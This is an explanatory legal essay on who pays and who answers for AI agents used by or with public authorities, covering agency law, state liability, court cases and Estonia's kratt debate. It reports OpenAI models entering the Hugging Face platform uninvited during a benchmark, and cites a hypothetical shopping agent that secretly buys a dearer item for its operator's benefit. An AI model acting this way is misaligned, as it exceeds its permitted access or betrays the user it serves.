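# Liability and accountability for AI agents in public administration

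## AI agents in government and the question of who answers for them

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions in other systems to reach a goal, without a person specifying each step. Public authorities, meaning state and municipal bodies that exercise public power, have begun to use agents for enquiries, certificates and files, and people have begun to send their own agents to deal with the authorities. When an agent makes a costly mistake, whoever loses money will want to know who must pay and who must explain. The authority, the company that supplied the software, the official who approved it or the person who sent the agent could be responsible. Since the "kratt" proposals of 2017 (a kratt is a folklore creature that works for its master), Estonians have also debated whether the software itself could be.

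Most of the law that determines who answers for an AI agent is older than the technology and grew out of cases about careless employees, faulty goods and officials who overstepped their powers. An agent resembles a clerk in some ways and a machine in others, so it is not obvious which of these rules should apply.

### What sets an agent apart from older automation

AI agents have no universally accepted definition, according to the CNIL's *Agentic AI* (2026), an article from France's data protection authority. It notes that a February 2026 report by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) lists around ten definitions. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs. It reserves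 "agentic AI" for several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue it over longer periods with little supervision. The distinction matters in practice mainly because a mistake is harder to locate when one agent has passed work to another.

Public authorities automated their decisions long before they had AI agents. An automated decision is an official decision that an information system issues without a person taking part in the case. These systems have usually applied fixed rules. Estonia's courts use a procedure close to this for small debts. A creditor files a claim of up to €8,000 through the national e-File system, an algorithm prepares a payment order from the parties' information, and the order can be enforced like a judgment. People still handle matters such as jurisdiction and the proper service of documents, so the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia*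 (2026) calls the procedure semi-automated.

In a system with fixed rules, someone has written down every decision path in advance. If a threshold is wrong, anyone who can read the rules can find the error, and two cases with the same data get the same result. Such systems can still do great damage, as when Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic to raise unlawful debts on a vast scale, but the damage can be traced to a written rule.

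An agent works in a loop. Its operator gives a language model a goal, some instructions and a set of tools, such as a query to the tax register or a form to submit. The model outputs a proposed action, surrounding software carries it out and feeds the result back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is finished or a limit stops it. Suppose the goal is to check whether a household still qualifies for a benefit, and the tax register returns nothing. A fixed-rule program does whatever its author wrote for an empty field. An agent may open a scanned pay slip in the file and enter a figure from it as the household's income. Nobody specified that step in advance, and the agent might have taken a different one if the file had been slightly different.

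The difference is one of degree, since an authority can restrict an agent so tightly that it has little left to plan. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI*, published in September 2026, a working group of government officials describes the usual division of labour, in which a person sets the goal and the boundaries and the system plans the steps. The boundaries matter for assigning blame because a person wrote them. The group also thinks that capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

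### What authorities let their own systems do

AI agents and public authorities interact in three ways. An authority may run an agent itself, a citizen or company may use one to deal with the authority, or an outside agent may enter a public system uninvited. Agents run by authorities are the best documented, and official descriptions of them are much more modest than the wider discussion about them.

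Ukraine has gone furthest of the countries considered here. Its assistant, Diia.AI, is part of Diia, the state's portal and mobile app for public services. The OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025) reports that users can request an income certificate in the chat and receive it at once. In May 2026 the assistant moved to the phone app, where it also issues residency certificates for adults and children, according to *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation. It also notifies users of traffic fines without being asked and supplies a payment link, but the ministry does not describe it as moving money by itself. The ministry still labelled the service an open beta.

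The assistant's power to act is real but narrow. A certificate contains only what a register already holds, so issuing one involves no discretion, which is the power to choose between lawful outcomes after weighing the circumstances of a case. Someone could still lose a tenancy or a loan because of a wrong certificate. The volume was small at first. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* reports that by March 2026 more than 200,000 people had used the assistant and it had issued over 6,000 certificates. That is roughly one certificate for every thirty users, so most people seem to have used it to ask questions.

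Estonia's Bürokratt does less than its reputation suggests and, by the definition above, is a chatbot and hardly an agent yet. The OECD's *Burokratt* (2025, since updated), an entry in its catalogue of national AI policies, lists it in 22 public-sector service environments as of March 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a page by its developer, the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), Bürokratt helps people find information about public services and passes them to a customer service representative when it cannot help. RIA runs a separate project, Aruait, to prepare the rules and technology for autonomous assistants "in the future".

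Even a chatbot raises the question of who is accountable for its answers. Users of Estonia's Bürokratt do not need to know which institution is responsible for their problem, because the network automatically directs them to the right source. This is convenient, but a user who gets a wrong answer has to work out whom to complain to. The state is also divided over the product. In November 2026, Estonia's justice ministry put Bürokratt on the yellow list in its review of popular AI applications, according to *Министерство предостерегло от использования трех ИИ-приложений* (2026) in the business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The ministry advised institutions, businesses and residents not to use three other applications at all.

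The United States opened America.gov in September 2026. The portal draws on more than 29,000 official sources to answer questions about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility. At launch it provides only information, but the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals from 2027, according to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026). The British government chose the AI company Anthropic to help build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, its main website, starting with advice for job seekers.

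As described above, none of these systems stops a benefit or refuses a permit. But the American timetable shows that at least one government plans to go further, and a system that can fill in an application would need little technical change to decide one.

Private companies are also involved in three of the four services. Google supplies the model and the cloud platform for Diia.AI and is a technology partner for America.gov, and Anthropic is helping with the British assistant. A person injured by an error in such a service sees only the result, but the error might have started in the company's model, in the instructions that the authority or a contractor wrote for it, or in the register that supplied the data.

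### Agents that come from outside

People do not need their government's permission to use an agent. In *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents*, Parazzoli and Monge (2026) observe that people already paste links to government pages into ChatGPT and ask it to explain a procedure or carry it out. Officials at Australia's tax office and at Services Australia, which pays the country's benefits, expect citizens to use agents to reach their services, according to Information Age's *Can you do my tax?* (2026). Estonia's government wants to give such agents digital identities. Prime Minister Kristen Michal expects them to compile reports and prepare declarations, according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents*. He wants it to be clear on whose behalf an agent acts, what rights it has, and "who is ultimately responsible".

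Here the principal, the person or body an agent acts for, is the citizen or the company. If a taxpayer's agent enters the wrong income in a return, the tax authority may lose money, or it may act on the false figure and harm the taxpayer. In either case, the authority did not choose the software and has probably never tested it.

An agent's label is a poor guide to which setting it belongs in. Parazzoli and Monge use "citizen agents" for anything that stands between citizens and governments. Ukraine's ministry calls Diia.AI a "fully-fledged personal agent", but the ministry runs it, sets its limits and chose its supplier. A user who asks it for a certificate looks more like a customer at a counter than an employer giving orders, and it would be odd for that user to bear the risk of a wrong certificate because the agent is called "personal".

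An agent that enters a public authority's systems uninvited has no relationship with the authority. The nearest documented illustration in the sources used here concerns a private platform. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence service, drew attention to a test by OpenAI in which a combination of its models accessed Hugging Face, a platform where AI researchers share their work. OpenAI had set the models a benchmark meant to measure their maximum cyber capability. The directorate treated the episode as a demonstration of advanced AI-enabled exploitation techniques. If models accessed a benefits register in the same way, the authority would be a victim, but it might also have to explain to the people whose records it holds why the models could get in. The developer would not have asked for access and may not have foreseen that its models would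 try to gain it.

### Paying and explaining

The phrase "who answers" can refer to two different duties. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Accountability is an actor's duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or superior. The forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition follows the political scientist Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum.

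There can easily be liability without accountability, or the reverse. A ministry can settle a claim out of public funds without anyone ever saying what went wrong. A minister can also give parliament a full account and resign while the affected households receive no compensation.

Software fits Bovens's scheme badly. An agent can output a paragraph that reads like a justification, but the paragraph need not match what produced the action, and no forum can impose a consequence that the software would feel. Chatbots "cannot be accountable for what they do", Sven Nyholm, a professor of the ethics of AI in Munich, told the BBC in remarks that the newspaper Eesti Elu reprinted. He concludes that public administration requires human beings because it requires accountability. His premise seems right, but the conclusion depends on what a person must be able to defend, and much of the disagreement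 about agents in government is about this point. If a person must be able to defend each decision individually, agents may only assist. If it is enough for a person to defend the system and the way it runs, an agent could decide many cases alone, much as Estonia's payment-order software already prepares orders that creditors can enforce.

Liability, for its part, comes in several kinds, and the choice among them often settles who wins.

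Fault liability arises only if the defendant fell below a required standard of conduct. The injured person has to show what a careful authority or supplier would have done, that the defendant did not do it, and that this failure caused the loss. When the case involves an AI agent, the evidence tends to be in test reports and activity logs, which the defendant holds.

Strict liability applies whether or not the defendant was at fault, so thorough testing is not a defence. The claimant must still prove harm and its cause, and often something more, such as a product defect. Legislators tend to use strict liability for activities and goods that remain dangerous even when handled carefully.

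Vicarious liability makes one person pay for a wrong that another committed, typically an employer for an employee's wrong at work. The employer is liable even if it was careful, but only if the employee committed a wrong. This requirement makes the rule hard to apply to AI agents, because software owes nobody a legal duty and so, strictly speaking, cannot commit a wrong. Lawyers who want the operator to pay must either treat the agent's error as the operator's own or extend the rule by analogy.

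Claims against public bodies often fall under a separate category, state liability, which is the duty of the state or another public body to compensate harm done in exercising public power. Whether state liability requires fault depends on the country and the kind of act.

### The benefits example

A hypothetical case makes these rules easier to compare. An authority uses an AI agent to check whether households still qualify for a means-tested benefit. The agent reads annual income as monthly, so a household that earned €18,000 last year appears to earn €18,000 a month, far above any plausible limit. The agent wrongly stops payments to 4,000 households.

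The authority later discovers the mistake and repays the arrears in full. By then some families have been evicted and others owe interest on loans they took out to cover the rent. These and other further losses average €1,200 a household, or €4.8 million in all. Repaying the arrears does not cover them, so the households bear them unless a legal rule shifts them to someone else.

A supplier built the agent under a contract that caps its liability at €300,000, or €75 for each of the 4,000 households. If the authority compensates every household and recovers the full €300,000 from the supplier, taxpayers bear the other €4.5 million. The households did not sign the contract, so it is a separate question whether the cap also limits claims they bring directly against the supplier.

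The official who approved the deployment saw no individual case. They could perhaps have asked for a test on a few hundred real files, which might well have exposed an error this crude. But their job may not have required such a test, and few officials could pay even a small part of €4.8 million.

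## Whose act it is: agency law applied to software

A person seeking compensation from a public authority must usually show that the authority committed the harmful act itself or is liable for whoever did. When a human committed the act, lawyers turn to agency law, which determines when someone acting on behalf of another person binds that person or makes them liable. Computer scientists and lawyers mean different things by "agent", so the shared name is not a reason to apply these rules to AI agents. American law, for one, does not accept a program as an agent in the legal sense.

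### How one person's act becomes another's

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the standard account of the American rules. It summarizes case law, and judges often follow it although no legislature enacted it. It defines agency as a relationship in which one party, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

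An agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. Instructions are never complete, so the agent may fill the gaps sensibly. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to send a document by overnight mail, who may choose the courier because the principal did not specify one.

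Apparent authority protects outsiders who deal with an agent. A company that gives an employee the title of purchasing manager may have to pay for an order it had privately forbidden if the seller reasonably believed the employee had authority to place it. That belief must come from the company's own conduct, not just the employee's claims.

A principal who learns the material facts about an unauthorised act and then approves it, or simply keeps the goods, ratifies the act and must honour it as if they had authorised it from the start.

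Under vicarious liability, the main rule for injuries, an employer is liable for torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) that an employee commits within the scope of employment. That scope covers assigned work and other conduct under the employer's control, but not an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The employer is liable if a delivery driver negligently injures a cyclist on the way to a customer, but usually not if the driver has taken the van to the coast for the weekend.

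### A program as an instrument

Under the Restatement, only a person or an organisation with legal capacity can be an agent. An official comment states that "at present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as the technology advances. The comment cites only one supporting article and none of the earlier scholarship against it. Legal scholars still disagree about whether the rule is right, though Kolt finds an apparent consensus that AI agents do not qualify as legal agents under current law.

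The user is still responsible for what the software does. A blow with a hammer is the act of the person who swings it, and American legislatures took much the same view of software when they dealt with online contracts. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Under Ohio's version, which the legal database Trellis reproduces, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew about or reviewed what they did. Despite the name, an electronic agent is a program that someone uses to act without checking each step, and it has no duties to anyone.

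The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) set out a more detailed rule in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which it adopted in July 2024 (UN Information Service, 2024). The model law has no force until a state enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on who an automated system's output is attributed to. If they have not agreed, the output is treated as the act of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and a surprising result does not by itself change this.

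Identifying the user can be difficult when one company builds a system, another hosts it and a third sends it instructions. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law recommends looking for the person with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its operating parameters and who benefited. The user need not have known about the individual steps. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because they might suggest that a system has a will of its own. Article 7 covers only which person an output is attributed to and leaves that person's liability to other law.

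An optional article 8 softens the rule for unexpected actions. Suppose an authority's purchasing agent orders office chairs at €9,000 each instead of €90. The seller cannot hold the authority to the order if the authority could not reasonably have expected it and the seller knew, or should have known, that something had gone wrong. But if the agent orders 90 chairs at the normal price when the office needs nine, the seller has no reason to notice the mistake, so the authority has to take the chairs or negotiate.

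The Model Law covers only contracts, so it would not apply to a tax assessment or a benefit decision. Its reasoning is still useful for agents that citizens use to deal with public authorities. A taxpayer who chooses an agent, sets it to work on a return and stands to gain from the result has the strongest link to what it files. The authority may have trouble proving that the agent was the taxpayer's, and a registered mandate would make this easier to prove.

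### An airline's chatbot and a trading algorithm

Courts and tribunals have seldom had to decide whose act an automated output was, and the best-known case concerned a small sum. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about flights. The chatbot told Moffatt that passengers could travel first and claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. It later admitted that the chatbot had provided "misleading words", according to Business Law Today, but argued that the correct information was available elsewhere on its website.

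Air Canada told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The argument was odd because employers have long been liable for their servants' conduct. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took the argument to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" in a passage quoted by Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for what appeared there.

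Rivers found negligent misrepresentation, which did not require agency law. The law firm Lerners summarizes its five elements as a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, negligence in making it, reliance, and a loss. Moffatt received C$650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The airline lost because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a more careful airline might have won.

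*Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in a message to a mailing list for legal scholars, called the decision low-level and its analysis rather superficial. But Rivers's answer to the separate-entity argument is hard to fault, and it agrees with the electronic-agent statutes and UNCITRAL.

It is harder to decide whose knowledge counts when no human was watching. The Singapore Court of Appeal faced this question in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), a dispute over trades on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange. In April 2017 a fault in Quoine's software cut off its outside price data, and most orders vanished from the platform. B2C2, a trading company, had programmed its algorithm to fall back on a price of 10 bitcoin per ether, another cryptocurrency, if market data ran out. The platform then automatically closed other customers' loss-making positions by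 buying ether for them at that price, about 250 times the market rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake, a doctrine that releases a party who made a fundamental mistake if the other side knew about it. Algorithms made the trades and have no knowledge of their own, so the court examined the state of mind of the programmer who wrote B2C2's software. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the judges asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that the other side would only ever accept such an offer by mistake, and had acted to take advantage of this. They considered what the programmer knew from the time of programming until the contract was formed. The programmer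 had set the price as a precaution and did not have the required knowledge. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that the court voted four to one to uphold Quoine's liability for reversing the trades.

Testing what the programmer knew suits a program with fixed rules like B2C2's, because the programmer had to choose the fallback price. The developer of an AI agent may never have thought about the situation it acts in. If courts consider only the developer's knowledge, they will rarely find any, and users will often keep windfalls that a human trader would have had to return. UNCITRAL's article 8 handles this better because its test is what the parties themselves could reasonably have expected.

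### The proposal to treat AI agents like employees

If software is only an instrument, its user's liability for an injury will often depend on whether the user was careless. An operator that tested and monitored its agent thoroughly might owe nothing for the harm it caused, whereas an equally careful employer would still have to pay for an employee's negligence. Some scholars want the employer's rule to apply to AI.

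Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, compares the AI system directly to an employee. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a literature review, Lior wants agency law amended to recognise programs as agents. She also thinks that liability depends on identifying the principal and that this may be difficult.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, reach a similar result more cautiously. They argue that because software has no intentions, the law should judge its behaviour by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, and hold the people and organisations that use it responsible. The standard might be negligence, strict liability or the highest care, depending on the activity. Operators could also be liable for training or supervising a program poorly, as employers are for supervising staff poorly.

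Their main principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. This is the best argument for the analogy. If a household that lost a benefit could recover its loss when a clerk had misread its form, but not when software had made the same mistake, an authority could reduce its liability by automating the work. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, add that attributing AI conduct to people through agency law serves the practical purpose of legal personality without making the software a legal person.

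### Where the analogy fails

Agency law can make human agents pay when they exceed their authority, but software has no money. Riedl and Desai describe an agent who may spend $100 on a delivery but spends $150. If the extra spending was unauthorised, a human agent has to pay the other $50. Human agents also implicitly promise outsiders that they have authority, and outsiders who lose money because that promise was false can sue them. An AI agent's inability to pay matters most when it has exceeded its authority, because the principal may then escape liability. Applied in full, agency law could therefore leave an injured person worse off than the hammer rule does. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Simon Chesterman's warning that agency "ceases to be useful at precisely the point" where AI's speed, autonomy and opacity cause the most trouble.

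The scope of employment is also hard to apply, because software has no purposes of its own in law. When OpenAI's models got into the Hugging Face platform during a test in 2026, it made no sense to ask whether they meant to serve their employer or were on a "frolic", the legal term for an employee pursuing their own ends. One solution is to treat everything an agent does as within its scope, which amounts to strict liability for the operator. Another is to judge scope by the task, the permissions and the foreseeable behaviour of such systems. Ayres and Balkin would presume that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. That presumption works well for ordinary mistakes, but less well for the bizarre ones that most worry critics of AI agents.

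A human agent also owes the principal a duty of loyalty, which means acting for the principal's benefit and not making a secret profit. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopper who asks an AI agent for an item under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, but software owes no such duty, and the shopper may never learn about the cheaper offer. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules for its models in February 2025 ranked the platform's instructions above the user's. A public authority that rents an agent from a supplier could have the same problem.

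It is also unclear who the employer would be. Under the Restatement, an agent counts as an employee if the principal has the right to direct how the agent does the work. A ministry sets an AI agent's task and limits, but the supplier trained the model and may be able to change it overnight. An AI agent may also pass work to other AI agents. A human agent who appoints a subagent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, but that responsibility is worth little if the appointing agent is software with no assets.

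Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, reject applying agency law directly to AI agents. They use it as a list of harms to avoid and look to engineering for part of the solution, particularly to application programming interfaces, through which programs send requests to one another. If the interface an agent uses does not accept instructions to stop payments, the agent cannot stop them, however badly it reasons.

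These failures do not defeat the fairness argument about the two households, but they suggest that a legislature persuaded by it should make operators liable directly, without first deciding whether software can have an employer.

### When a public authority gives wrong advice

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. A US public authority whose chatbot made the same mistake could often avoid being bound by what the chatbot said, because US courts rarely hold the government to an official's unauthorised promise.

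The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1947. Farmers in Idaho told a federal insurer's local representatives that they were reseeding winter-wheat land with spring wheat, and the representatives assured them that the whole crop was insurable. Published regulations excluded reseeded wheat, so when drought destroyed the crop, the insurer refused to pay. The Court accepted that a private insurer might well have been bound, but ruled for the government by five votes to four. It held that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official is exceeding his or her authority, even if the official does not know the limits. Justice Jackson argued in dissent that the government should have to turn the same "square corners" as the people who deal with it.

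*Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990) concerned Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder on a disability pension, who asked a Navy employee how much he could earn without losing it. The employee gave him an out-of-date rule and form. Richmond relied on them, earned too much as a school bus driver and lost six months of benefits, worth $3,993. The Supreme Court held that he could not have the money, because the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only as Congress has authorised by law, and an employee's mistake cannot authorise one. The justices left open whether wrong advice could ever bind the government in cases that do not involve such payments.

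This is defensible because, if wrong advice bound the state, any official could change the law by misreading it. A chatbot makes the problem more serious, since it can give thousands of people the same wrong answer. Binding the state to that answer might be very expensive, but refusing to do so leaves those people with losses they had no practical way to avoid.

European systems protect some legitimate expectations, meaning a person's justified reliance on what an authority has led them to expect. Under EU law, the Court of Justice requires precise, unconditional and consistent assurances from an authorised and reliable source. The assurances must also comply with the law, which wrong advice usually does not. National law can be more generous. Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority generally cannot take back money it granted unlawfully if the recipient trusted the decision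 and has spent the money. This does not protect recipients who gave false information or should obviously have known the grant was unlawful. A promise to issue a decision in future binds a German authority only if the competent body made it in writing. A person who relies on a formal decision therefore has much stronger protection than one who relies on a chatbot's answer.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

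New York City in effect tested these rules when it launched a chatbot on its MyCity website in October 2023 as a "one-stop shop" for business owners, as Associated Press' *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law* (2024) reports. Journalists tested the chatbot the following year and found that it told businesses they could do things that were illegal. It said that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could reject tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026).

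Mayor Eric Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the service online. THE CITY (2024) found that New York had more prominently described it as "a beta product" and told users not to treat its responses as legal or professional advice. Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable". The city had taken it down by 4 February 2026, nearly two years after the first reports.

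If a café owner followed the chatbot's advice on tips, the workers could still claim their money, since they had no part in the conversation and the chatbot could not waive their rights. The owner probably could not hold the city to the chatbot's answer. *Merrill* and *Richmond* are federal cases, but New York's courts are similarly strict. In 1988 the state's highest court let the city revoke a building permit it had issued by mistake for a Manhattan apartment tower, and the developer eventually had to remove twelve floors. A chatbot's answer is a much weaker basis for reliance than a permit, especially with a disclaimer beside it.

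The owner would have a better argument against punishment. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court overturned the convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after state officials assured them they had the right to refuse. It is an open question whether a city's chatbot counts as an official for this purpose, and the disclaimers would not help the owner.

A European court would probably also refuse to let the owner keep the tips. General information with a warning attached is neither precise nor unconditional, and no assurance can make an unlawful practice lawful. The two systems would differ more if the city, using an AI agent, had mistakenly issued a formal grant and the owner had spent the money. In Germany the owner often would not have to repay it, whereas under *Richmond* the mistake would give the owner no right to it.

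### The benefits example

Assuming that the law allows software to stop benefits, the 4,000 wrong decisions are the authority's. It deployed the agent, gave it the task and used the results to run its own scheme. The supplier's control over the model may support a separate claim against the supplier, but does not make these the supplier's decisions. The authority could not avoid responsibility by arguing, as Air Canada did, that the software acted for itself.

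The American rule against unauthorised promises gives the authority no defence to the claim for arrears. The households are claiming what the statute gives them, and an agent's misreading cannot take away a statutory benefit, just as the adviser's mistake in Richmond could not create one. The doctrine of legitimate expectations adds little, because the households are complaining that the authority acted unlawfully, not that it broke a promise.

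The authority's liability for the further losses of €4.8 million is less certain. If a court treats the agent as an instrument and requires fault, the households must show that the authority was careless, for example by never testing the agent on real files. If the court follows the employee analogy, it can compare the agent with a competent clerk, who would not have read €18,000 a year as €18,000 a month. The authority would then be liable for the full €4.8 million even if it had tested the agent thoroughly, unless the rules on state liability protect it.

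## Whether the software itself could be liable: Estonia's kratt proposals and legal personality

Under agency law, an injured person has to look for someone behind the software to sue. Some lawyers and legislators have suggested making the software itself the defendant. The software would then need legal personality, which is the capacity to hold rights and duties of one's own and, in practice, to own property, make contracts and be sued. People have legal personality from birth, and legislatures found it useful to extend it to companies.

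Estonian officials suggested giving robots legal personality, and in 2017 the country became known for being about to do so. But the lawyers who analysed the idea for the government opposed full personality from the start, and the proposal they wrote was mostly about contracts.

### The robot-agent of 2017

In October 2017, Estonia's Economy Ministry was considering a new legal category, the "robot-agent", somewhere between a legal person and an object that someone owns, according to Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person*. Siim Sikkut, who ran the government's IT strategy, saw advantages in giving AI the same legal standing as people and companies. He hoped for new rules "within a couple of years", but the ministry still had to find the political support.

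Marten Kaevats, a government digital adviser, told Emerging Europe that "the first full draft of the law" had come out on 16 October. He was probably referring to a commissioned legal analysis, dated 15 October, which set out options and was not a bill. *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist* (Pihlakas, 2018) contains lightly reworded excerpts on liability from this "kratt law" report.

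The analysis began with self-driving cars, because Estonian law held the driver responsible even when the car was driving itself. It then widened to robots in general, so that parliament would not need a new law for every new machine. A robot's body could be just a server, so the software now called an AI agent could have qualified as a robot.

The lawyers described four scenarios. In the most ambitious, a robot would become a robot-agent with limited legal capacity once its owner registered it, and the law would treat it as a thing for some purposes and as a person for others. A second scenario would keep the robot as a thing, much like an animal, but let its owner consent to contracts through it. A third would leave contract law unchanged and set out the duties of manufacturers and keepers (the people who own or hold robots) in a separate robotics act. The narrowest would change only the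 rules on motor vehicles.

The robot-agent's limited capacity would have worked like that of a child or an adult under guardianship. The keeper could allow certain kinds of contract, consent case by case, or apply a "pocket-money rule" that let the robot spend a set sum freely. Anyone dealing with the robot could check these limits in the register in real time. A seller would see, for example, that an agent with a €5,000 limit could not validly place a €9,000 order. Making the limits public is a sensible answer to the problem of apparent authority, and it does not depend on the robot owning anything.

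In their analysis, the lawyers proposed no way to hold a robot itself liable for injuries. They saw no reason to treat it as capable of committing a tort or a crime, because the law would recognise its conduct only in its keeper's interest. Keepers and manufacturers would remain liable. The lawyers rejected the argument that strict liability would frighten people away from autonomous vehicles, and relied on compulsory traffic insurance to make the risk bearable. They were more worried about proof, because a victim suing a manufacturer has to show that a defect in very complex software caused the harm.

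The robot-agent could therefore have bound its keeper to a purchase, but it would not have paid compensation for an injury. Pihlakas reports that the lawyers were convinced that legal personality for robots was neither necessary nor sensible, then or in the foreseeable future. Triniti, the law firm that prepared the ministry's analysis, told Bloomberg that giving robots personal rights and responsibilities "goes against Europe's humanist history of law".

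### Why the 2019 taskforce rejected personality

The debate continued through 2018. Invest in Estonia's *AI and the Kratt Momentum* reported that, a year into it, opinion was leaning towards general rules on liability for algorithms rather than separate rules for each sector. The government had meanwhile set up an expert group chaired by Siim Sikkut. Its May 2019 report opposed legal personality, a single "kratt act" and a central register of autonomous systems (Estonia's AI Taskforce, 2019). Sikkut had seen advantages in legal personality nineteen months earlier.

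The taskforce gave two main reasons against legal personality. First, it said that kratts, its word for AI applications, are human tools that carry out tasks people set, even when they have much freedom in how they do so, and that nobody knew of a system with intentions independent of humans. Second, it said personality would create "illusionary legal certainty" and leave the question of liability unsolved.

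The second reason is much better than the first. The law already gives personality to companies, which also pursue purposes that people have set for them. But even if a program is declared liable, someone still has to decide how much money it must have, who provides that money, and what happens to a victim when the money runs out.

The taskforce wanted the law to attribute a kratt's actions to whoever uses it, instead of giving the kratt legal personality. When a public authority uses a kratt to exercise public power, state liability law would treat the act as the authority's own, and the authority could not avoid responsibility by blaming the developer or bad data. If the authority had not taken sufficient measures before and during use to make sure the kratt worked properly, the law would treat the damage as wrongfully caused by the authority.

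For private users, the taskforce started from the principle that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the cost of its errors, even unpredictable ones. It hesitated to apply strict liability to all uses. Courts could decide case by case whether a use was dangerous enough for strict liability, and insurance could cover the risk. Special rules could wait, and the most likely candidates for them were medicine and service robots. The taskforce also wanted a review of the burden of proof, since the technical evidence may be inaccessible to consumers.

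This was more useful to a victim than the robot-agent, because a household that lost its benefit would know whom to sue, which creating a new category of legal person does not guarantee.

### The general law that Estonia dropped

The Justice Ministry (Justiitsministeerium) still proposed a general law on algorithmic systems, though for a different purpose, in *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2020), a formal statement of intent to draft legislation. The ministry planned to consult on a bill in the first half of 2021 and expected it to take effect in 2022.

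The planned act was about fundamental rights and covered fixed-rule programs as well as ones that learn. The ministry's examples show why. In Sweden, an algorithm with an error rate of 10–15% had stopped payments to 70,000 unemployed people. In Spain, an algorithm had denied 500,000 people help with their electricity bills.

Users of high-risk systems would have had to produce a written assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, keep certain data and supervise the system continuously. Supervision meant risk management and periodic validation, and did not require a person to review each decision. The intent also proposed conditions for automated decisions, which the 2026 bill on automated procedure addresses again. It reopened the question of registration as well, on the ground that without a central overview the state could not know which systems affected people's rights.

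The intent did not cover civil liability. The ministry thought that the EU would probably take up the subject and left it for separate analysis.

Estonia never passed the act. Nyman-Metcalf, a former member of the taskforce's legal working group, writes in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that the government gave up on a general national law once the European Commission announced its plans for an AI regulation in 2021, and focused on the EU negotiations instead. A 2019 study from her university, Tallinn University of Technology, had already advised against a single AI law because the issues were too disparate and much of the technology too immature.

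The EU's AI Act regulates how companies and authorities develop and use AI systems, but it does not give an injured person a claim for compensation. Estonia waited for the Act, which left the liability question raised in 2017 unanswered in Estonian legislation. The agent-code bill of November 2026 revived one part of the robot-agent idea, a public record of who is behind a program. Press reports wrongly described the bill as granting software legal rights.

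### Electronic persons in the EU

Estonia's debate coincided with a more prominent one in Brussels. In a resolution of 16 February 2017, the European Parliament (2017) asked the Commission to study several ways of compensating people for harm caused by robots, including compulsory insurance, compensation funds, and limited liability for manufacturers, owners and users who paid into a fund. A registration number would link each robot to its fund. The last option was to create, "in the long run", a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused.

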